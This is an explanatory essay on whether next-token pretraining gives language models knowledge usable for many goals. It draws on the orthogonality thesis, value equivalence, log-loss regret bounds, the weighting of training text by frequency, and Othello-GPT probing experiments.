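# Whether next-token pretraining gives language models knowledge that serves any goal

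## The claim and the background it needs

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers begin its training with next-token prediction. The network takes a passage as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document and has learned a good deal of chemistry, case law and chess. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant or an agent.

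Some writers on AI draw a conclusion from that order of events. The model learned its facts before anyone gave it a task, so the facts may belong to no task in particular, and a goal that arrives later, by design or by accident, could put all of them to use. The argument has four steps:

1. Frontier models get most of their knowledge from next-token prediction. (Tested in *What pretrained language models represent about the world* and, for future models, in *What happens as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training*.)
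2. The next-token loss, the quantity that training pushes down, contains no task reward. (*What each training loss forces a model to learn*.)
3. So the knowledge is not cut to fit one goal. (The same section, with evidence from real models in *What pretrained language models represent about the world*.)
4. So it can be joined to many goals. (*Whether one pretrained model can serve many goals*.)

The claim also depends on an unstated premise, that post-training leaves the knowledge intact and usable. *What a model keeps in view while carrying out a task*, *What reinforcement learning changes inside the network* and *What knowledge post-training loses and what can be recovered* cover this premise.

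The claim is that next-token pretraining gives language models goal-general knowledge, which supports good decisions for a wide range of goals, including goals absent from training. Knowledge is task-shaped if it includes only what one task or reward requires.

### Intelligence, goals and the cost of keeping them apart

Step 4 resembles an older idea, the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) proposed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what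 is logically possible, and adds that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, separates a weak form, which says that such agents can exist, from a strong form, which says that pursuing an odd goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. He points out that if aliens paid a million dollars per paperclip, people would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make lots of them. Arguments about catastrophic risk use the thesis to deny that success in training a very capable system guarantees that the system will value human welfare (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025).

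A person can accept the thesis and still reject the claim about pretraining, because the thesis concerns which agents could exist. Perhaps for every goal there is a possible agent that pursues it brilliantly, but each agent's knowledge is specialized for its own goal and of little use for the others.

An agent with limited memory and computing time may have knowledge that serves only some goals, because acquiring and storing knowledge uses up both. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design (engineers could build a system for any goal) from orthogonality at runtime (one running system can switch between goals). Runtime switching is easy in a system with separate parts: a world model that represents the state of the surroundings and how it changes, a planner that searches over actions, and a reward function that ranks the results. Engineers can replace the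 reward function and leave the rest alone. But planning afresh at every step is slow, so many systems learn a policy that maps situations straight to actions, and a policy learned for one reward may be useless for another. A system that learns everything from one reward picks up only the information relevant to that reward, an idea that theorists make precise as value equivalence. If the goal changes, the system can't recover information it never learned.

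The essay concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off, not a default. Pretraining on text changes that trade-off, because a developer can train broad knowledge into a model once and reuse it for every later purpose. A commenter on the essay thought the result would be a limited orthogonality, covering whatever goals are plausible under the training distribution, which in practice means goals that people might have. That range is much narrower than Bostrom's "almost any" goal.

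*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises an objection from biology on the same point. It argues that completely separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A base model has no such needs, but the people who wrote its training text did, and they wrote far more about food, money and each other than about the arrangement of pebbles on a river bed. So even a perfect predictor of human text would have knowledge biased towards human concerns, though the bias would be weaker than an animal's.

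If a model's goals can easily be changed without losing its knowledge, developers can correct those goals without rebuilding its competence, and anyone who steals the weights can redirect that competence just as easily. A mistake in setting the goals would also leave a system fully able to pursue the wrong thing. If changing the goals makes the model less skilled, badly redirected systems would tend to be clumsy.

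Goal-general knowledge is different from having no goals, and either can occur without the other. For example, a machine with one fixed goal could still have knowledge that would serve many others. *FAQ*, an online essay on "goal agnosticism", argues that a pure predictor has no default preferences about the outside world, which is close to the view of language models as simulators. The essay expressly denies that the term means an optimiser with a replaceable goal.

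### The next-token loss and KL divergence

For a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the next-token loss of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually occurred. Suppose a passage runs "She took an umbrella because the forecast was for" and the next word is "rain". If the model assigned "rain" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ nats (or exactly one bit, with logarithms to base 2). At a probability of 0.8 the loss is 0.22 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The formula has no term for how anyone uses the prediction, so the loss is the same whatever the reader's goals are.

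Now suppose that over many passages like this one the next word is "rain" 80% of the time and "snow" 20% of the time, while the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The model's average loss is 0.69 nats. A perfect predictor would still average 0.50, because the text itself is uncertain; this floor is the entropy of the text. The excess of 0.19 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

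$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the text and $q$ is the model's. The divergence is zero only when the two agree. It is not symmetric. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ changes it to 0.22, so machine-learning papers specify "forward" or "reverse" KL. Training does not change the entropy of a fixed body of text, so lowering the next-token loss is the same as lowering the KL divergence between text and model.

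### How developers build a 2026 model

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's account of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents every stage of training. The largest model has 375 billion parameters. Its pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and took most of the computing budget. The team says this stage "gives the model most of its knowledge". Mid-training used the same loss on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully, including long documents and transcripts of agents at work. Supervised fine-tuning used about 330 billion tokens. These proportions support step 1, though token counts are only a rough guide to where knowledge comes from.

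They are imperfect support for step 2. The loss contains no reward, but developers choose the text with tasks in mind, so their goals can influence a base model through its training data without any change to the loss function. The K2 Team chose their data mixture using the benchmark scores they predicted for it, and the family's pretraining data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA generated new questions and answers modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks. In a trial on a related base model, continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens with such data raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9.

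In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example answers that they wrote or selected for a task. The loss is still next-token prediction, but on text that shows the behaviour they want. SFT usually comes directly after pretraining. The K2 Team put it last for their flagship, to fix weaknesses that appeared after reinforcement learning, such as trouble with unfamiliar agent software.

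Reinforcement learning (RL) is where a reward first enters the loss. The model writes its own answers to a prompt, something scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that scored well. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the quantity to maximise as

$$\frac{\text{average reward}}{c} \;-\; \text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{current model} \,\|\, \text{reference model}),$$

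where both averages run over the training prompts, the reward scores the current model's own answers, $c$ is a constant, and the reference model is a frozen copy, typically the model as SFT left it. The KL term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy, and a smaller $c$ gives the reward more weight against it.

The reward has two main sources. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction serves as the score. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists preference selection among its crowd workers' jobs and says post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution. In RL on checkable tasks, a program scores the model by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on the model's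 code. NVIDIA used both kinds for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), with tasks ranging from olympiad-level programming to searching company filings for financial evidence.

Many developers now run this stage several times in parallel and combine the results. The K2 Team trained one RL expert for each of five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and merged them by combining their weights. DeepSeek also trains separate experts, each with SFT followed by RL, but it then trains a single model to imitate them all by minimising the reverse KL divergence (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

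A small experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how much RL depends on the training that came before it. They rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after 40 training steps without progress. Another that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned, because it almost never received the reward. When near misses earned partial credit, RL could teach behaviour that the base model practically never showed. RL therefore depends strongly on earlier training when the reward is all-or-nothing, as it often is in checkable tasks, but not in every case.

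### Stored, readable and used

When researchers report that a model "knows" something, they may mean that the fact is stored in the weights, that someone can read it out, or that the model uses it when acting. Someone can read a fact out by prompting the model or by using a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the fact from the network's internal activations.

A woman's neighbour once told her that the library shuts early on Wednesdays. She may not think of this when asked for the library's opening hours, but she answers at once when asked whether there is a day when it shuts early, so she had stored the fact and the right question lets her recall it. The next Wednesday, she drives to the library at five o'clock without recalling the fact and finds it closed.

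Step 3 of the argument requires only that the model store knowledge, but step 4 also requires that the model use it, since knowledge that never affects a decision can't serve a goal. People often cite evidence that a model stores knowledge as evidence that it uses that knowledge.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the gap between storage and recall on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it when shown the source passage up to the point where the fact appears. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two in each direction. For instance, a model might correctly say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could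 not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The storage test is itself a prompt, though a very generous one, so it could miss a fact that is in the weights but that neither of its questions elicits.

The gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model uses in its answers can be wide. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model. The probe separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. The model's written answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 points, but a ranking score and a detection rate are different quantities, so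 the subtraction doesn't properly measure the gap. The probe also learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model. Even so, the written answers missed more than half of the hazards, while the activations held enough information to rank the cases almost perfectly.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied action directly by having gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, steer through a small text maze with a key and a locked door. It recorded 3,194 moves. In three cases examined closely, the model chose to walk into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Across all moves, written reasoning brought the chosen action closer to what the model's decoded beliefs and inferred preferences recommended, reducing the average shortfall from 0.467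 to 0.268 on the paper's scale. Over the same stretch of reasoning, the agent's position became harder to decode, and the probe's exact accuracy on unfamiliar states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Some of the improvement may come from the measure, since few moves look clearly wrong when the estimate of the agent's position is vague. But judged by a probe at the end of the reasoning, the model would have seemed to have lost track of the maze, even though its moves had become more consistent.

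## What each training loss forces a model to learn

Step 2 of the argument is about the loss, which contains no task reward. Step 3 is about the resulting knowledge, and it doesn't follow automatically, because a model with finite capacity leaves something out whatever loss it trains on. A model trained on a loss built around a task can leave out anything that makes no difference to the task. The next-token loss penalises every omission, but the penalty is very small for things that rarely come up in text.

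### Losses built around a decision

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. Engineers usually train the model first, to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and plan with it afterwards. But a more accurate model isn't always more useful. A household robot's model might predict the flicker of a television perfectly while misjudging the height of a step. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's accuracy correlated poorly with how well an agent could control its surroundings, a problem researchers call objective mismatch.

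A decision-aware loss penalises a model's errors only to the extent that they affect decisions or values. Value-aware model learning, for example, penalises the difference between the next state's expected value under the learned model and under the true dynamics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that errors about a feature that affects none of the relevant values add nothing to this loss. Ordinary likelihood training on camera images, by contrast, penalises errors in every pixel, including those irrelevant to the reward.

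Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined precisely what such a loss requires. Imagine a courier who travels between four stops (the depot, the market, the harbour and the station) and can take a bus or a tram from each. The services are unreliable, so a model of the city lists, for each stop and each service, the probability of ending up at each of the four stops. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each service at each stop. A function $v$ gives every stop a number for how good it is to be there. The Bellman operator looks one step ahead:

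$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the bus from the depot reaches the harbour 70% of the time and the market 30% of the time. The harbour is worth 10, the other stops 0, the fare is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Taking the bus is then worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 5.3$. A model that wrongly has the bus reaching the station instead of the market 30% of the time also gives 5.3.

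Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if their Bellman operators give the same result for every policy and function in it. The wrong bus model is value equivalent to the true one as long as the market and the station have the same value.

### How many goals it takes to pin down the world

Adding policies or functions to the set can only reduce the number of acceptable models, and the true model always remains among them. The courier's city is small enough that we can count how fast this happens. It has 8 combinations of stop and service, each with four probabilities that add up to 1. Three of the four are therefore free, so a model of the city has 8 × 3 = 24 free numbers.

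If we add a function that is 1 at the harbour and 0 everywhere else, and include the policies "always take the bus" and "always take the tram", an acceptable model must have the right probability of reaching the harbour in all 8 cases. This fixes 8 numbers and leaves 16 free, since the remaining probability can be split among the other three stops in any proportions. Adding a similar function for the market leaves 8 free. Adding a third for the station leaves none, because the depot gets whatever probability remains, so only the true model is acceptable.

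Grimm and colleagues give a general bound on the number of free numbers, $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk)$, for $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions. With 4 states, 2 actions and 2 policies, the bound is $32 - 8k$. It starts at 32 because it treats all four probabilities as free for each pair of state and action. The constant function, which is 1 at every stop, expresses only the rule that probabilities add up to 1, and it lowers the bound to 24. Each further independent function removes 8 more, leaving 16, 8 and then 0.

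A function adds a new requirement only if it isn't a weighted sum of the earlier ones. For example, once the model handles the harbour and the market separately, a courier who values the harbour twice as much as the market adds nothing new. A thousand goals that combine the same few concerns could therefore leave most of the world unspecified. Specifying a city with 1,000 stops would take 999 independent functions. But one goal can supply several of them, because an agent that plans many steps ahead applies the operator repeatedly and may get a new function each time.

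*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) concludes from results like these that a model's accuracy has a clear meaning only relative to stated policies, value functions and outcomes. By that standard, a model of the city that is perfect for one courier could be useless for another.

### Training on one reward and training on many

The count above allows any function. An agent with a single reward needs far fewer: the value functions of its possible policies, each of which gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from every state. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues proved that a model can get all of these right and still be wrong about the world. Suppose the buses carry adverts that have no effect on the courier's pay or journeys. Every policy would have the same value in a model where the adverts change at random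 as in one where they never change. The best policy according to either model would also be best in the real city.

So a loss for one reward can produce knowledge that is task-shaped in an exact sense, at no cost to the task. Grimm and colleagues connect this to MuZero, the DeepMind program that learned go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on the error in these value functions. The idea is still in use. In *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals from recorded data, a predicted state only needs to have the same value as the real one for the current goal. (*What a model keeps in view while carrying out a task* covers state abstraction, the general theory of which differences between states an agent can ignore.)

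Training on rewards doesn't always have this effect. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied when the world's true dynamics can be reconstructed from the action values learned by an agent that never trained a model of the world. In a maze where only the exit carries a reward, the value of a square depends on its distance from the exit. The value of a move therefore shows whether it brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to. If every square instead carries its own arbitrary reward, almost any choice of rewards gives each square a different value, so the value of a move identifies where it leads.

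In a finite world without chance, one such reward is enough. In a world with chance, the general guarantee requires as many goals as states. For every number of states from four up, the paper also constructs worlds in which no single reward is enough, even given the action values for every policy and discount factor.

This is consistent with the result about adverts. The adverts would be recoverable only if the courier's employer paid slightly different amounts depending on which ones the courier saw, and people rarely write rewards like that. The agent's values would also have to be accurate enough to reflect the difference.

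In practice Letcher and colleagues recovered more than their theorems promise. They trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agents' action values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model of the arm that the researchers extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies planned inside that model were close to optimal for new goals, including reaching a given joint speed, which training had never rewarded. The researchers needed a separate algorithm to extract the model, so the agents had stored more about the arm than they were using. A task reward therefore permits narrow knowledge but doesn't always produce it. (A related theorem, that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, comes up in *What happens as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training*.)

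### What a small predictor can miss

A model that predicts every transition correctly is value equivalent for every goal. But when a model is too small to predict everything correctly, training it for accurate prediction can be worse than using a decision-aware loss, as Proposition 3 of Grimm and colleagues shows. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the next-token loss, selects the model that gives the data the highest probability. It may not select a model that would serve the task exactly, even if one exists within the size limit.

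In a slight adaptation of their three-state example, an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it arrives home. From the park or the shop, every action leads straight home. At home, the agent can choose action A or B, which lead to each place with the probabilities in the first row of the table. A is better because it leads straight back home more often. For each action, the model can adjust only the probability of the park, and must split the remaining probability equally between home and the shop.

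| | Action A: home, park, shop | Action B: home, park, shop |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalent | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The maximum-likelihood model gets the probability of the park right, which leaves A with a 0.3 probability of home, so a planner using this model picks B. The value-equivalent model gets the probability of home right for both actions, so a planner using it picks A. But the value-equivalent model is a terrible predictor, with infinite log loss, because it gives zero probability to an outcome that happens 40% of the time.

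The maximum-likelihood model becomes the better one if the goal changes. Suppose the agent now wants to reach the park. A gets it there with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.2, and the maximum-likelihood model has both numbers right. The value-equivalent model gives A no chance of reaching the park, so a planner using it picks B. That model was perfect for the first goal but lacks the knowledge needed for the second.

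Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on a four-room grid, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, while limiting the capacity of the models. On the grid and the ball game, value-equivalent models led to better policies in every setting they show, and the advantage was greatest for the most restricted models. Every test used the goal that the loss was designed for, so the results don't measure how much specialising hurts performance when the goal changes.

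A base model is much larger than these, but it also has to leave things out, because the world its text describes is larger still. For any particular goal, a model of the same size trained for that goal might do better. So pretraining may not give a model the best possible knowledge for every goal, but step 3 is only the claim that the knowledge isn't selected to fit one goal.

### What good prediction guarantees for any goal

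Unlike a decision-aware loss, the next-token loss gives a developer who lowers it a guarantee for decisions that nobody had in mind during training. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, illustrate the problem with a weather forecaster. Some users might check only whether the forecaster put the chance of rain above or below 50%, while others might care about the exact figure, and a forecaster who does well by one standard can do very badly by the other. They prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a low excess log loss also limits the excess loss under every other smooth, convex measure that rewards honest probabilities, up to a constant that depends on the measure. They extend the result to larger sets of outcomes.

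A similar guarantee covers decisions directly. Suppose an outcome $x$ has true distribution $p$ and the model predicts $q$. Someone chooses an action $a$ and receives a utility $u(a,x)$ between 0 and 1. Let $a_p$ be the best action according to $p$ and $a_q$ the best according to $q$. The regret is the utility that the person loses on average by relying on the model:

$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}_p\,u(a_p,x) - \mathbb{E}_p\,u(a_q,x).$$

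According to the model, $a_q$ is at least as good as $a_p$, so $\mathbb{E}_q\,u(a_q,x) - \mathbb{E}_q\,u(a_p,x)$ is zero or more. Adding it can't make the right-hand side smaller:

$$\text{regret} \le \big[\mathbb{E}_p\,u(a_p,x) - \mathbb{E}_q\,u(a_p,x)\big] + \big[\mathbb{E}_q\,u(a_q,x) - \mathbb{E}_p\,u(a_q,x)\big].$$

Each bracket compares the average of a single quantity under $p$ and under $q$. Because that quantity lies between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by at most the total variation distance, $\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any event. So the regret is at most $2\delta$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that $\delta \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)/2}$. The KL divergence here is the model's excess log loss, $e$, so

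$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{e/2} = \sqrt{2e}.$$

The same bound holds for averages over many contexts, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives this bound for a single prediction, with losses in place of utilities. If utilities range from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the bound is 100 times as large.

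With an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the regret is at most $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$, or a fifth of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. The regret can be this large. If a team has a 60% chance of winning and a model puts it just below 50%, the excess loss is about 0.02 nats. Someone who relies on the model bets against the team and is right 40% of the time instead of 60%, so the regret is 0.2.

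In other decisions the same amount of excess loss may do little harm. In Hutter's example, an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, and sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 12.5%. Suppose the true chance is 20%. A forecast of 50% has an excess loss of 0.19 nats but still leads to the right choice, the umbrella. A forecast of 10% has an excess loss of only 0.04 nats but leads to choosing sunglasses, with a regret of 0.06.

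Lowering the excess log loss is a reasonable policy for someone who doesn't know which decision will come up, because the bound holds for every utility function on the same scale, including ones nobody thought of during training. The bound is the best mathematical support for step 3.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound holds only on average over the training text. If a topic makes up a fraction $f$ of all contexts, the excess loss on it could be as high as $e/f$ without raising the overall average above $e$, so regret for decisions on that topic is only guaranteed to be at most $\sqrt{2e/f}$. Regret can never exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing for topics with a share below $2e$. With an excess loss of 0.02, that means any topic that makes up less than 4% of the text, which includes nearly every subject people write about.

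The bound also covers only decisions that don't change the predicted outcome, an assumption Hutter states explicitly. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but giving a patient a drug does affect the outcome. Suppose doctors reserve a strong drug for their sickest patients. In the medical records, death follows the strong drug more often than a milder one, and a perfect predictor of the records would reproduce that pattern. A doctor who compared the predictions for the two drugs would avoid the strong one even if it saved lives. Text also contains clinical trials and explanations of cause and effect, so a language model may well learn that the drug works, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

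Length is another problem, because few useful decisions depend on a single token. The excess loss on a passage is the sum of the excess losses on its tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, a 25-token answer has an excess loss of 0.5 nats, and the bound is already 1.

It is also hard to tell whether a real model's excess loss is close to 0.02 nats per token, because that requires an estimate of the text's entropy, which is the floor on the loss. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use a floor of about 0.317 nats per byte for recent web text, but allow for anything from 0.260 to 0.334. At roughly four bytes per token, that range is about 0.29 nats per token wide. A model with a loss at the top of the range could have an excess of anything from 0 to 0.29, which would put the bound anywhere from 0 to almost 0.8. At the upper end, the guarantee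 would be empty for every topic that makes up less than half of the text.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) shows that the estimate also depends on which formula researchers fit to the losses of existing models. One common formula puts the lowest possible loss well above zero, while another allows it to be zero. Zero is plausible for a fixed collection of text, because a long enough passage usually occurs only once in it and so has only one continuation. But a model that learned all of those continuations would partly be memorising chance details of the collection, and wouldn't necessarily know more about the world.

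Base models are far more useful than these bounds guarantee. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer part of an explanation in *The Coverage Principle*. If a developer can sample many answers and pick out the good ones, or reinforce them with RL, the model only has to give good answers a reasonable chance. They measure this with coverage, which depends on how often an answer from the data is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than in the data. Suppose one answer in a thousand in the data is of an unusual kind, and a small training sample happens to contain none. A model that copies the sample's frequencies gives such answers zero probability, so its KL divergence is infinite, but its coverage fails for only one answer in a thousand.

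Next-token prediction provably tends to produce good coverage, and coverage, unlike KL divergence, needn't get worse as answers get longer. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to answer length while coverage stayed about the same. Further training sometimes improved KL divergence but worsened coverage, so a lower pretraining loss doesn't always mean a better starting point for later tasks. The theory assumes that good answers to the later task already occur reasonably often in the training data, so pretraining on text can't be expected to cover things that people don't write.

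### Frequency as a priority

The average loss weights the error in each kind of context by how often that context occurs. Suppose a fact comes up in one context per million, and the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.7% when it should be certain. This error of 5 nats adds only $5 \times 0.000001 = 0.000005$ nats to the average loss. Now suppose that in 5% of contexts the model puts the chance of a comma at 57% when it should be 50%. This error of 0.01 nats adds $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$ nats. Fixing the commas would lower the loss 100 times as much as learning the fact.

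A model with unlimited capacity would learn both general rules and individual facts. In a limited model the two compete for space, although a single fact may take up much less of it than a general rule about commas. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out what a model of fixed size should learn first to predict text as well as possible. Their theory treats text as a combination of syntax, which recurs everywhere, and facts, a few of which are very common and most of which are rare. The best small model learns the syntax first and then the facts, roughly from most to least common.

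In one experiment, researchers trained models of different sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared in the training data far more often than others. Small models learned only the most common facts, and larger ones gradually added rarer ones. Each model failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, even after training had repeated them many times, and made up answers when asked about them.

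Models trained on ordinary web text show signs of the same pattern. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets their initial weights and other random details of training. The models disagreed more about musical notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs than about web text. When models trained on the same data disagree, the data don't determine the answer for a model of that size. But such material may also be harder to predict, so frequency is probably not the whole explanation.

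Frequency is a poor guide to importance. A warning about a rare drug interaction might appear in only a handful of documents but matter enormously to the few people who need it. Even within a single context, errors of the same size add equally to the loss, whether they are in the odds between "but" and "however" or between "milligrams" and "micrograms". A loss designed for prescribing drugs would penalize only the second error.

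Next-token prediction has no task reward, but it gives the most weight to the subjects people write about most, and within those subjects to whatever most improves the prediction of the text. A base model is therefore likely to have detailed knowledge for goals that depend on common subjects, such as cooking, programming or persuading people, even though nobody trained it for those goals. If a goal depends on something people seldom describe, training did little to teach the model what the goal requires. Step 3 is right that the knowledge isn't specific to one goal, but it is more useful for some goals than for others.

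Developers can change these priorities by choosing different training text, as the K2 Team and NVIDIA did with benchmarks in mind. If they raise a subject's share of the text from one context per million to one per thousand, the same 5-nat error adds 0.005 nats to the average loss, ten times as much as the commas add. A base model's knowledge therefore depends partly on what people chose to write and partly on what its developers expected to need.

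## What pretrained language models represent about the world

A network could lower its next-token loss by learning how events unfold, or by learning many patterns of wording that happen to predict the next word. Knowledge of how events unfold would help with goals that nobody had in mind during training, but patterns of wording might fail when a new goal leads to unfamiliar situations. Researchers can't determine from the loss which of the two a model has learned, so they look inside networks and test them on altered tasks.

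### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips every line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's colour. The written record of a game lists only the squares played, such as C5, and leaves out the colours and the flips.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They didn't give it the rules or describe the board. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because another model trained without any games that opened with C5 had an error rate of 0.02%.

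The researchers trained probes to test whether Othello-GPT represented the state of the board. After each move in many games, they recorded the activations at one layer, a list of 512 numbers, and paired them with the true contents of a square (empty, black or white). They trained each probe, a small classifier, to predict the contents from the activations on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the other 20%. Othello-GPT's weights stayed fixed. Even an untrained network's activations contain some information about the moves, so the researchers trained the same probes on one for comparison. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong on the trained network and about 26% on the untrained one.

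Those probes had a hidden layer. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the failure to the labels, which were "black", "white" and "empty". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both colors in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the perspective of the player about to move, linear probes were right 99.6% of the time. So when a probe fails, the model may still represent the information in a form the researcher didn't test for.

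### Editing the board

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network might never use it. A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations partway through the computation so that the probe decodes a different board, then checks whether the predicted moves change to match.

Li and colleagues did this in 1,000 positions, changing one square in each. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing moves and illegal ones. Without the edit, the predictions had an average of 2.68 errors, because they still fitted the old board. With it, they had 0.12. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a single addition at each layer,

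$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $d$ is the direction that the linear probe uses for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account of these results, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so the model may be able to find legal moves with a shortcut that doesn't require the complete board. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, so the model probably uses both the board and the shortcut.

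An intervention therefore shows that a representation affects the output in the cases tested, but the model may rely on something else in other cases. Neither method shows that the representation is complete or that the model would use it for a different task. Experiments with Othello can't show whether the model would do so, because predicting legal moves already requires information about the state of the board.

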